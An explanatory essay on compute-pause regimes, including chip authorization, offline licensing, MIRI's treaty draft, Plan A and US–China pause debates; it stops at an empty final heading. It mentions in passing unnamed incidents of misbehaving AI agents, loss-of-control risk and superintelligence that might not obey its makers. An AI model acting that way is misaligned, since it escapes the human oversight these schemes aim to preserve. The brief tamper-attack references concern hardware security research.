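# Whether a compute pause regime works without the United States or China

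## How a chip-authorization scheme would work and who would have to take part

Under a chip-authorization scheme, the chips that train and run AI systems would keep working only while they received fresh, cryptographically signed permission from designated bodies. Supporters say that if AI development turned dangerous, these bodies could stop signing and so cut the world's AI computing capacity for a year or two while governments prepared. No such scheme exists yet. The United States and China are home to the leading AI developers, and nobody can compel either country to join. The scheme's value therefore depends largely on what it would achieve if one or both stayed out, or joined and later left.

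### Why chips are a handle on AI

Developers train AI models by running enormous numbers of calculations on specialised chips, often more than 100,000 chips for a leading model, and need more chips to run the finished model for users. This computing capacity is called compute. Because chips differ in speed, analysts usually count them in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the rated performance of a single H100, a data-center chip made by the American company Nvidia.

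A seller can withhold a chip because it is a physical object, as *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out, whereas people can copy AI's other inputs, data and algorithms, and send them anywhere. High-end AI chips for data centers made up less than 0.00025 percent of all chips produced in 2023, so rules about them could leave phones, cars and laptops alone. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) adds that compute is easier to detect and count than the other inputs, because large training runs need physical sites that draw a lot of power, and the number of operations performed gives a rough measure of what a model can do.

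Very few companies can make these chips, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). TSMC of Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced processors. Only ASML of the Netherlands makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print their finest circuits. Three firms (SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, Micron in the United States) supply high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that sits beside the processor in a leading AI chip. A rule binding these companies would cover most new AI chips, wherever the buyers were.

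Governing AI through chips is getting harder, though, because developers need less compute each year to reach a given level of ability. Ansari also cites start-ups that have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across several continents at ordinary internet speeds, which leaves no single large data center to find. It is unclear whether distributed training can keep up with the best models, but even supporters of chip controls mostly regard them as a way to gain time.

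### Buterin's proposal

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, is one of those supporters. In his January 2025 essay *d/acc*, he asked what regulation he would favour if AI risk were high and very powerful AI were perhaps five years away. His first choice was legal liability for harm, with the hardware lock as a fallback if the world needed something more forceful. He wanted to be able to cut the compute available worldwide by roughly 90 to 99 percent for one to two years at a critical moment. Such a deliberate, temporary cut is called a compute pause.

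Manufacturers of industrial-scale AI hardware would build a small trusted chip into every unit, but consumer devices would not have one. Once a week, three major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties, would each issue a signature. The chip would let the hardware run only if it had received all three signatures. In normal times, the bodies would sign every week and developers would hardly notice. The bodies would start a pause by withholding their signatures.

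Because all three bodies must authorize the chips, each holds a veto over every locked chip in the world. Silence has the same effect as refusal, so a body that lost its staff or its keys would also halt the hardware.

The signatures would also be the same for every device, so no one could authorize one machine without authorizing them all. Buterin suggests that chips could even require proof that the signatures had been published on a public blockchain. He had militaries in mind, because he considers them the most likely source of an AI catastrophe and expects ordinary safety laws to exempt them. Shared signatures would leave no practical way to let a favoured user keep running its chips while others had to stop.

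He deliberately left out consumer hardware. He also considered the nuisance of a weekly online check a protection, because people would resist extending the scheme to their laptops. Aiming for 90 to 99 percent coverage rather than full coverage would also avoid forcing harsh measures on small countries.

That target implies a minimum level of participation. Switching off every locked chip cuts the world's compute only by the share those chips hold, so a 90 percent cut requires at least 90 percent of the world's compute to be under lock, and a 99 percent cut requires at least 99 percent. Chips outside the scheme for any reason can therefore hold at most 10 percent of the total at the low end of Buterin's range and 1 percent at the high end. Several small countries could fit within that margin, but a single country with 15 percent of the world's compute could not. These limits assume that compute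 outside the scheme doesn't grow during the pause. A country that doubled its capacity in that time would have to start with half as much.

Buterin also thought that if limits were necessary, they should fall on everyone equally, and that getting there would take "the hard work of actually trying to cooperate". He objected to the thinking behind export controls (government rules that ban sales of chips or chipmaking machines to certain buyers, or require a licence for them) because it relies on trusting only one's own side. He objected more strongly to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who had argued that the United States should race to a decisive lead and then essentially force China to accept a cap. Buterin thought this risked combining the dangers of a race with those of centralised power.

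Buterin has not softened his position since. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (November 2026), he criticizes a plan that the blogger Scott Alexander wants to keep as an option, in which safety-minded AI companies build the largest lead they can, pause among themselves at the brink, and use the lead to make their AI safe. Buterin considers this functionally the same as open jingoism, since both assume that "we are the good guys". A pause run by one bloc against another would therefore differ from the one he proposed, even if it used the same hardware.

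### Offline licensing

Buterin's lock is one of a family of designs called offline licensing. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes the basic version. A regulator writes a short digital message, the licence, that states how much work a chip may do, and signs it with a private key. The chip stores the matching public key, which it uses to detect forgeries. When the chip starts up, it checks its memory for a valid, unused licence. It then counts its own work, for example in clock cycles, and halts when the allowance runs out. Each licence has a higher serial number than the last, so the owner cannot use one twice.

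"Offline" means that the chip does not need a constant internet connection, because someone can bring the licence to it on a storage device. Intel already runs a similar commercial system, Intel On Demand, which sells customers licences to unlock extra functions on their processors.

Permission expires so that a chip stops by default, without the regulator having to send a command to switch it off. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, explains that no signal will reliably reach a chip in an unknown building, behind shielding, with no network connection.

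Most offline-licensing designs, unlike Buterin's, let the issuer keep some chips running while shutting down others. In the version that O'Gara and colleagues describe, each licence can name the one device it is for, which also stops an owner from copying it to other chips. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, count this selectivity as an advantage, because a regulator could refuse to renew the licence of a chip found in a prohibited country. The difference matters politically because, under Buterin's rule, a coalition could not switch off a rival's locked chips without switching off its own.

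His rule also creates a technical problem. In Petrie's 2025 design, the chip generates a random number that the next licence must match, which prevents old licences from being reused. A signature meant for every chip cannot match each chip's own number, so the hardware would need another safeguard, such as a protected clock, to tell this week's signature from last month's.

### How ready the hardware is

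Nobody has built a lock strong enough for a treaty between rivals. In April 2026 Ansari graded twenty hardware mechanisms on a scale with four steps: currently deployable, near-term, requires R&D, and speculative. Off-switches built into chips came out as "requires R&D", which means that they look technically plausible but have no working prototype. Remote disablement by withholding a licence received the same technical grade, and a grade of speculative for its politics. Cryptographic control shared among several parties, the nearest thing on the list to Buterin's three signatures, was speculative outright. (Ansari was grading joint approval of individual training runs, which is more complicated than a weekly yes or no for everything, so the grade may be somewhat harsh on Buterin. But open questions such as who chooses the signatories, and what happens when one of them fails to respond, apply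 to both.)

Ansari, drawing on earlier work by Onni Aarne and colleagues, estimates that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop such mechanisms, which would then take another 4 years to spread widely enough. At that pace, a programme that began at the end of 2026 would take five and a half to eight years and finish between about 2032 and 2034. That would be too late if world-threatening AI is less than three years away, as some of the people Buterin describes in his November essay think it may be.

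A faster but weaker option is to add offline licensing to existing chips through a firmware update, which changes their low-level software. Al Ramiah and colleagues estimate that engineers could have this ready within about a year, but they rate its resistance to tampering as low. Petrie's 2025 design is meant to be highly resistant, with thousands of tiny security circuits spread across each new chip. Each circuit stops some essential function when its allowance runs out, and an attacker would have to defeat most of them without damaging the chip. By Petrie's figures, 10,000 such circuits would take up about 0.5 percent of the area of an H100. Ansari suspects that the circuits are too small to hold proper defences against an attacker who measures their power use or disturbs their voltage. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), Petrie, Aarne and colleagues instead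 propose sealing the whole chip in a tamper-proof case with a supervising processor. They concede that early versions may have to compromise on security.

How much this weakness matters depends on the adversary. Ansari argues that even a government with a first-rate laboratory could not practically tamper with thousands of chips one at a time. He worries more about a back door inserted at the factory, and argues that a realistic standard is hardware that shows inspectors evidence of tampering. That standard is sensible for treaty members, because evidence restrains a government that wants to stay in good standing, but it does little to restrain one that has openly left the treaty.

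For the next few years, then, a pause would probably have to use cruder methods. David (in Somerville) (2026), who disclaims expertise, concludes in a December 2026 forum post, *Recent work on AI workload verification*, that a treaty signed today would probably mean shutting down data centers and relying on inspectors and satellites. Koopmanschap and Barten also treat complete shutdown as the dependable last resort, provided the chips are in monitored buildings where an operator can cut the power. Such a pause needs the host government's cooperation even more than a lock does, because the government has to let the inspectors in.

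### Whose consent the scheme needs

Manufacturers have to build the lock into the chip, and they are unlikely to do so unless a law or treaty requires it. The scheme therefore needs the governments that have authority over the chip designers and factories. It also needs the governments of the countries where the data centers are, since they can admit or refuse inspectors, and enough states to support the signing bodies and respect their decisions.

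Every chip made before the lock is introduced is outside the scheme until someone finds it and monitors, modifies or dismantles it. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Researchers had traced 15.7 million of them to a particular company, and between hundreds of thousands and millions had no known owner. O'Gara and colleagues warn that the stock of unlocked chips grows as long as the mechanisms are delayed.

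New chips look easier to control. Koopmanschap and Barten think that tracking them from the factory, and halting production if necessary, would be enough today. But they assess only technical feasibility and set sovereignty aside, so they in effect assume that the governments in charge of the factories have agreed.

Ansari expects the strongest resistance to be over sovereignty. The ability to disable chips remotely gives its holder power over other countries' infrastructure, and states that import their chips have good reason to fear it. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the usual model for an AI inspectorate, works with its members' consent and cannot shut down a reactor remotely. Petrie and colleagues would spread the authority by requiring approval from all, or a majority, of a chosen group of governments. That makes it harder for one state to abuse the power, but each government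 still has to accept that others can disable its chips.

A government that will not accept this can refuse to join, withdraw after joining, or stop funding a signing body, with or without formally leaving. If it never joins, its existing chips stay unlocked, and any factories it controls can go on making more unlocked chips. If it withdraws, it may already depend on locked chips that still need signatures from the bodies it has left.

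If the United States, China or both stayed out, a partial coalition of the remaining states would run the scheme. Without China, the United States and its allies would hold most of the chip supply chain but face a rival with its own AI developers and chip industry. Without the United States, the scheme might include China, but Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would be based outside it. Without either, the scheme would depend on the middle powers, the other states with significant influence in trade, diplomacy or chipmaking. These states host the factories of ASML, TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix, but few of the companies whose AI the pause is meant to slow.

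## The case that nothing works unless both powers are in

The argument that a pause needs both the United States and China assumes that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every cognitive task, would endanger the whole world no matter who built it. If so, a pause that covered every developer except the one best placed to build it would change who built it and when, but perhaps not much else.

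Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, put rough times on this. If the United States paused alone, they estimated, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but left everyone else alone, the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years. Buterin wanted a pause of one to two years, so an American pause would buy between a quarter and a half of it. With the United States as the missing power there would be no delay at all, because most of the leading developers are American and would simply carry on. (These are times to reach the point where the leader stopped. Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how much further away superintelligence is.)

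Some people who accept this reasoning want a deal that brings in both powers. Others conclude that the United States should not pause at all while China keeps going.

### A treaty led by Washington and Beijing

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction. They drafted the full text of a treaty that would halt the creation of more capable AI models, possibly for decades. Existing models could keep running, so this is not a compute pause in Buterin's sense.

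The draft bans training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and leaves smaller runs unrestricted. GPT-4 was the first model to use more than 10^25 operations, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, so the legal maximum is less than a tenth of what GPT-4 used. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10^24, would also have been over the limit.

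Anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents in one place, about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025, would have to move them to a monitored site. Governments would use supply-chain records, power consumption, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections to look for existing chips, and would track new ones from the factory.

The draft also bans research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. Scher and colleagues say they dislike this ban but see no alternative, because better algorithms have been cutting the computation needed for a given ability to about a third each year. At that rate, a single H100 could do the work of 16 after roughly two and a half years, and inspectors would have to look for individual chips. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, few enough for interviews and intelligence work to reveal most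 violations. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), a follow-up paper on how to check compliance, leaves open which research a treaty should forbid, and that question may be harder to negotiate.

Neither government has to trust the other. American and Chinese inspectors must both approve each monitored training run, and each country keeps using its own intelligence services to look for cheating. An Executive Council, whose only members at first are the two powers, makes decisions unanimously.

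Other countries that joined would get security benefits and access to AI infrastructure, while those that stayed out would be unable to get AI chips or the equipment to make them. If a country tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, carry out narrow cyber or military attacks on the facilities involved. Scher and colleagues believe that a sufficiently worried coalition led by the United States and China could either bring in every other potential developer or suppress its work.

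This judgement about geopolitical weight has no detailed model behind it, but it is plausible for most countries. Few governments could get advanced chips if the United States and China both opposed it. The record on nuclear weapons is less reassuring. Scher and colleagues note that the Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, yet India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons outside it and North Korea did so after leaving. They consider even one such failure intolerable in the case of superintelligence.

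The draft offers less protection if one of the founders leaves. A member must give 12 months' notice, and during that time the council and its technical body may act to stop the departing state from later building superintelligence. But the council needs unanimity and its members can veto the technical body, so these measures look far easier to apply to a small member than to the United States or China.

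To explain why rivals would sign, MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the agreement to wartime alliances between enemies. Britain and the United States fought alongside the Soviet Union against Hitler, and the Chinese Nationalists and Communists suspended a civil war to resist Japan. These examples show that deep mistrust need not prevent cooperation, but in both cases an enemy army had already invaded. With superintelligence, governments would have to act on a forecast, and MIRI acknowledges the objection that the threat is not yet clear. Scher and colleagues themselves wrote that, as of mid-2025, neither government was worried enough to agree to a halt.

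### Plan A

The other detailed proposal for a two-power deal is Plan A, which the nonprofit AI Futures Project published in July 2026. Thomas Larsen, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors wrote it. Vice President JD Vance read the group's earlier scenario, AI 2027, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Plan A is a year-by-year story, which AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* calls "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the story, as Gan (2026) summarises the dates in *Agreements Have a Clock*, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and restart in 2040. Without the deal, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030.

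Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, sets out the terms in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, find the existing ones, and move them all to data centers that the other side can audit. The planners estimate that they could find 98.5 percent of existing chips, which would be well above the 90 percent needed for the low end of Buterin's range but just below the 99 percent needed for the high end.

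The planners calculate that if China hid the remaining 1.5 percent of compute and used it as dangerously as possible, the country would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. They want to make progress within that time. After an initial halt, both countries would raise a shared ceiling on AI capability at the same pace, and companies would publish their research methods. Once AI reached the level of top experts, the two countries would hold it there and use it to work out how to make superintelligence safe.

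Scher and colleagues would stop much earlier. The planners are sympathetic to an immediate halt, which they call Plan S, but expect it to collapse within about a decade. *Executive summary*, by the American blogger hardlyworking1, quotes them as noting that the START nuclear treaties fell apart after thirty years. Nate Soares of MIRI, by contrast, predicts in a comment reproduced in thezvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026) that people working on safety with AI's help would probably settle on wrong answers and push ahead regardless. He still thinks Plan A might produce evidence that persuades leaders to switch to a full stop.

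Buterin's pause would cut the world's compute, whereas Plan A lets compute keep growing while governments hold capability down. This difference matters a great deal if a member leaves. Tom Davidson points out in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* that total compute in the scenario grows about 100-fold by 2033 and a further 100-fold by 2040. If the deal broke down, the race would resume with up to 10,000 times as many resources.

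The planners propose "mutually assured compute destruction". China would build its new data centers in Canada and the United States would build its own in Mongolia, each within easy reach of the other's forces. If the deal collapsed, each country would try to seize the other's sites, and the owners would destroy their chips to prevent it. This is at least a serious attempt to make leaving unattractive, but it depends on both owners destroying enormously valuable property when the other side moves to seize it, and on Canada and Mongolia agreeing to host the sites.

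Third countries otherwise matter little in the plan. Alexander writes that including them "isn't strictly necessary", because no other country can really do much with AI. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo says he expects the deal to start with the two powers and eventually include every country with a major AI programme or a part of the chip supply chain.

China has a reason to sign because it is behind, and an enforced tie is better than losing. The planners think Beijing also shares some of the fear of moving too fast. But the United States would be giving up its lead, which makes the deal harder to sell in Washington. hardlyworking1 adds that a treaty would be harder to reach if the United States lost that lead first, so the chance may not last. The planners also expect strong opposition from the leading American AI companies. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes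 Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that an alarmed president could not simply impose such a plan, because private companies own the data centers, Congress controls the money, courts would hear constitutional claims, and a formal treaty needs the Senate's consent. The planners mostly set this problem aside by assuming that the American government acts wisely. They put the chance of Plan A or something like it happening at 5 to 20 percent.

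### The case for not pausing while China runs on

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on the AI industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. President Trump rejected the idea the next day. According to *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026), he argued that the United States was ahead of China, that "whoever wins AI wins", and that winning would help to deal with the risks. Two days later Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that a moratorium would mean losing the edge to China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to hold AI companies accountable for what they made, but thought it important to stay ahead. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) cites Reuters for both men's views.

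In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America had to win the "AI war". That July the administration called its AI action plan "Winning the AI Race". According to *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), the plan was based on the idea that whichever country dominated AI would gain overwhelming economic, military and geopolitical advantages.

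A government that pauses can bind only the companies under its own laws. David Sacks, the former White House "AI czar", put the American lead at six to nine months in an interview covered in *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* (Moriarty, 2026). If that is right, and a leader loses a month of its lead for every month it pauses, a one-year pause would erase the lead. China would then reach the dangerous capabilities first and manage them under its own rules, while the United States would have given up its influence over the technology and some of its ability to defend itself. The world would still face the danger, so the pause would have achieved very little. Scher and colleagues want a treaty for the same reason.

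Some who make this argument are themselves worried about safety. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that AI will soon be powerful enough for governments to repress their citizens on an unprecedented scale, and even to shift the balance of power between nations, so democracies must stay ahead of the Chinese Communist Party. The News International's *Is AI race with China makes safety second priority?* (2026) reports that Amodei similarly called for a slowdown, but only as far as the United States can slow down without China catching up. On this view, Washington can give up some of its lead for safety, but not all of it.

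Companies that want to avoid regulation have an interest in this argument, and Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how they pressed it on the government. That is a good reason to check their claims about China, but it doesn't make the claims false. How the argument sounds in Beijing is a more awkward problem. Chinese experts told Qi, who writes for the state-run *Global Times*, that both sides of the American debate wanted to contain China and preserve American dominance. China has little reason to join a slowdown that is acceptable only while China stays behind.

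China's participation would answer only some of the objectors. Anyone who opposes a pause purely because China would continue should accept a joint pause that inspectors could verify. Anyone who wants the United States to win has a reason to reject even that, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would give up the American lead. They reply that a lead is worthless if the winner cannot control what it builds. But if superintelligence would probably obey its makers, losing the race to an authoritarian government is the greater danger. Much of the disagreement between the two camps is about whether superintelligence could be controlled, which evidence about chips cannot settle.

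### The premise both sides share

Both camps assume that a great power outside the pause could finish the AI development that the others had stopped. That power would need enough compute, the ability to reach and pass the frontier, and the will to do so, and the other countries would have to be unable to prevent it. If any of these conditions failed, a partial coalition could gain more time than either camp expects.

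Compute is the easiest to measure. The planners calculate that someone with 1.5 percent of existing chips would need more than a decade to become a decisive threat. Whether a power outside the deal would become such a threat therefore depends on how large a share it holds and whether it could add to it. The United States would clearly have enough chips. China's position depends on its present stock and on how many chips it could make or buy during the pause.

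Catching up is less certain than the six-month estimate suggests. Kokotajlo argues that Chinese progress largely depends on American progress, so slowing the United States would slow China too. In Gan's illustrative model, a follower six months behind takes 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. To finish, China would also have to go beyond the frontier with nobody ahead to learn from. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, a notable shift from the plan he helped write, which was built on a joint deal. None of this would hold back the United States if it stayed outside the pause, since its companies would have no gap to close.

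Even if the missing power could finish, it might not want to. Chan (2026), in written testimony to a House committee, said that Chinese policymakers wanted to use AI as a general-purpose technology to strengthen many industries, and were not aiming for artificial general intelligence, AI that matches humans across all kinds of tasks. *The Myth of the AI Race* similarly disputes that the two countries are on the same path to a single finish line. If so, China might stay out of a pause and still not build what the pause was meant to prevent. Counting on this for long would be risky, though, because Beijing could change its goal, and an American pause would give it a chance it doesn't have now to take the lead.

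The remaining assumption is that nobody could stop a great power that was able and willing to keep going outside the regime. The two-power plans rely on chip export controls and sanctions to hold back every other country, so they evidently depend on these measures working, but they leave open whether the same measures would work against a great power. Attacking data centers would be far more dangerous against a nuclear-armed great power than against a small state, but withholding chips and chipmaking machines might still slow one down. How much it would slow China depends on whether China can replace what it now buys abroad. For the United States, it depends on whether Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands would be willing to cut off a country they rely on for defence.

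## The case that the United States and its allies could pause without China

If withholding chips can hold China back, the United States may not need China's consent to slow down. The United States and its allies would limit China's compute, build a lead in AI, and use part of that lead to develop AI more slowly and safely. China could join later, when it had less hope of winning. Amodei has argued for most of this since early 2025, but he wants a slowdown, not a full stop, and he rejects an American pause that leaves China out.

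### Building a lead and spending it

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, estimates that the United States has about nine times as much compute as China, and Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts it at ten times. Parrack thinks the United States is only a few months ahead in AI research and that compute is its real advantage. More chips let a country use AI more widely as well as improve it faster, so a country with nine times as many could run nine times as many copies of an equally good model.

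Parrack therefore thinks the United States can accept the drawbacks of "pacing". Pacing means holding frontier research below its maximum speed, for example by capping the compute companies use for it, while those companies continue to deploy AI.

Export controls would stop China from closing the gap during a pause. Amodei explained the logic in an early 2025 interview with the podcast ChinaTalk. A country can stay ahead by accelerating or by holding its rival back. Accelerating leaves developers less time to be careful, whereas denying chips to China widens the lead without requiring American developers to hurry. If the United States were two years ahead, he suggested, it could "spend six months of those two years" making its own systems safe and still be 18 months ahead. If the two countries were level, neither could easily accept the delay.

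American companies would have to slow down together, or the careful ones would lose business to less careful competitors. Amodei thinks this is manageable because one law can bind them all. With China, he would rely mainly on restricting its access to chips rather than on its promises.

Amodei's June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, proposes a coalition of democracies that would share chips and chipmaking machines freely among themselves and deny them to adversaries. Members would also coordinate their safety rules, defend one another, and share the economic benefits of AI. Like-minded countries would join first. Others could follow if they met the coalition's standards, as it became "less and less attractive to be outside it". Amodei hopes the whole world would eventually join, but he thinks the coalition is worth building even if it doesn't.

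His company, Anthropic, wants the United States to have a large lead in capabilities for a similar reason. In its May 2026 paper, it argues that this would give talks with China about AI safety the best prospects. It thinks a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 is possible if Washington closes the gaps in its controls.

### How much of a slowdown Amodei wants

Amodei became more cautious about AI during 2026 but never called for a unilateral pause. In his January essay, quoted in thezvi's *On The Adolescence of Technology*, he called stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable" but saw a path to "a slight moderation". He wanted to make room for that by cutting off China's chip supply, which he told Axios "gives us the time and the buffer to deal with these dangers properly", according to the financial site Finviz's summary of the interview.

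In June he proposed regulation modelled on aviation. Independent testers would examine the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block the release of a model that failed. He left room for harsher measures if AI came to seem less like an aeroplane and more like nuclear material that could be made into weapons.

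Amodei's September essay calling for a slowdown followed several incidents involving misbehaving AI agents, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed him. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that the essay also asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centers outside China.

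On 6 December, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei wrote that the United States should not pause unless China does too, AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026) reports. He called the chances of China joining "very low" but added that "we should try". EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026) adds that he doubted a joint halt would last. He preferred to slow AI worldwide through national regulation, chip controls, and limits on distillation (training a model on the outputs of another developer's model).

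His caution about a full stop makes sense. If the United States had nine times China's compute and cut it by 90 percent, the low end of Buterin's range, it would have slightly less compute running than China. After a 99 percent cut, it would have less than a tenth as much. The advantage Parrack relies on would disappear while the chips were off. Pacing preserves it because most of the chips stay in use.

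If each month of pausing uses up a month of lead, a one-year halt would erase a 12-month lead and halve a 24-month one. The argument is therefore much stronger for a slowdown of some months than for a shutdown of one to two years.

### Aschenbrenner's plan to win first

Leopold Aschenbrenner's plan, which Buterin objected to, is a more aggressive version in which the United States would negotiate only once it had practically won. He proposed it in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*.

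He thought hopes for an earlier safety treaty were "fanciful". He argued that arms control in the 1980s was stable because the United States and the Soviet Union each had thousands of nuclear weapons, so a side that cheated by building a few more gained little. With AI, a lead of a few months might be decisive, and either side would be strongly tempted to start a secret crash programme.

Democracies should instead aim for a lead of perhaps two years. They could then use parts of it for safety, for example by delaying development for six months during an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems. With a lead of only two months, they would have no time to spare and would almost certainly continue without a delay.

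Aschenbrenner proposed that the United States offer China a deal once it was clear that the United States would "decisively win". China would accept safety norms and limits on the spread of dangerous technology. In return, the United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. His precedent was nuclear non-proliferation, in which Washington offered help with civilian nuclear technology and backed the rules with its military power.

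Aschenbrenner's plan is now mostly of historical interest, because Washington did not protect the US lead as he expected. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, finds his forecasts more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions, and notes that commercial deals and looser export controls departed from the security response he had predicted. In January 2026, for example, the Trump administration was moving to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China, which Amodei called "crazy" in an interview for Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026).

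### Whether pressure would harden Beijing

Both versions put coercion before agreement, and China may respond by refusing to agree. Stan reports that Beijing dismissed Amodei's September essay as a Cold War script within two days. Qi quotes experts who warned that zero-sum thinking could split the global AI supply chain. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants.

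Aschenbrenner's own predictions suggest that China might react badly to an American lead. He expected superintelligence to let its owner find and destroy a rival's nuclear forces, and he warned that both sides would have tremendous incentives to strike first. A Chinese government that believed this would have good reason to speed up, steal what it could, or attack before the American lead became decisive. Aschenbrenner hoped that a generous offer would prevent a last-ditch attack, but Beijing would probably foresee an American victory well before Washington was confident enough to make the offer.

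One reply is that pressuring China sacrifices little, because China isn't interested in limits anyway. Amodei told ChinaTalk that, as he understood it, American officials who tried to discuss AI safety with China had found little interest. But the United States had been restricting China's access to chips since 2022, so those talks cannot show how Beijing would have responded without that pressure.

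A more persuasive argument is that the slowdown itself doesn't require China's agreement. If the controls work, the coalition can slow down for six months however angry Beijing is. China's resentment becomes a problem later, when the coalition has used up its lead and must either persuade China to accept limits or speed up again.

The coalition's offer to China at that point matters a great deal. Aschenbrenner would have the coalition promise to stay out of China's internal affairs. Amodei would require members to reject AI-powered repression, which Anthropic says the Chinese Communist Party already practises. To join, Beijing would have to change how it governs as well as how it develops AI. There are good moral reasons for that condition, but a coalition that wanted China in a pause would probably need a separate, narrower agreement without it.

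The coalition could also soften its tone. thezvi supports export controls but thinks an aggressively adversarial framing makes good outcomes less likely. Washington would give up almost nothing by softening its language, although Beijing would presumably still object to losing the chips.

### Whether Washington would ever spend the lead

Most reasons for building a lead are also reasons for keeping it. If a few months could decide military supremacy, giving up six months of that lead looks reckless. Nobody can measure the lead precisely, so a government can always decide that it is still too small to allow a pause. In Anthropic's favourable scenario for 2028, for example, the American lead is still growing, and the United States uses it to set norms, spread its technology, and gain leverage over Beijing, but the scenario does not include a pause.

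The American politicians who cite China as a reason not to regulate mostly want AI development to go faster. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, quotes Senator Ted Cruz as saying that the way to beat China is to "outrace them in innovation" and avoid European-style rules. Industry lobbyists used competition with China to argue for a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. According to Qi, when Mike Johnson rejected a moratorium, he added that AI companies could regulate themselves. The United States was ahead on all the measures above at the time, but this did not make him more willing to slow down.

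Amodei answers that a close race would be worse because companies would feel more pressure to release models without proper precautions, and governments would hesitate to restrain them. This is plausible, but a government with enough of a lead to be cautious may still choose not to be.

Parrack offers a better argument for persuading Washington. If pacing sets research back some months but preserves the advantage in compute, the government can slow down without giving up what it most needs. That will appeal only to officials who agree that compute matters more than having the best model. Anthropic, for example, considers having the most capable models the most important part of the competition.

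Congress could also commit the country in advance to a delay under set conditions. Under a law like the one Amodei proposed in June, a failed safety test could trigger the delay, so no president would have to judge when the lead was large enough. But his proposal mainly concerns the release of models. A company that could not release a dangerous model might still use it internally to build the next one, so a law meant to slow development would also have to cover training and internal use.

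### What would have to be true

The coalition must first keep China's compute small for long enough. That requires the chip-supplying allies to cooperate, inspectors to catch most smuggling, and China's own chip industry to stay behind. Amodei told ChinaTalk that Chinese chipmakers would probably catch up over 10 to 15 years, which he considered almost irrelevant because he expected the critical period to fall between 2026 and 2030.

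Export controls make much more sense if very powerful AI is close. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen advanced chip export controls* argues that there is a strong case for the tightest controls governments can enforce if superintelligence is achievable and hard to imitate, and China is racing towards it. That case weakens if progress levels off for a long time.

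An advantage in compute must also give the United States and its allies a lead in time. Anthropic says that Chinese companies have stayed close to the frontier by smuggling chips, using data centers abroad, and distilling American models. In 2024 Aschenbrenner feared outright theft of the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. If China stole the weights of the best American model, it would catch up immediately and could start improving the model with whatever chips it had. If the United States then slowed down, China could move ahead.

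Finally, the coalition has to finish the safety work before its lead runs out. Amodei's figure of six months was an illustration, and nobody knows how long it would take to make an AI system safe once it is more capable than the people checking it. If the work takes several years, the coalition will lose its lead first and will then need China's agreement to keep going slowly.

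## The case that middle powers could begin without either

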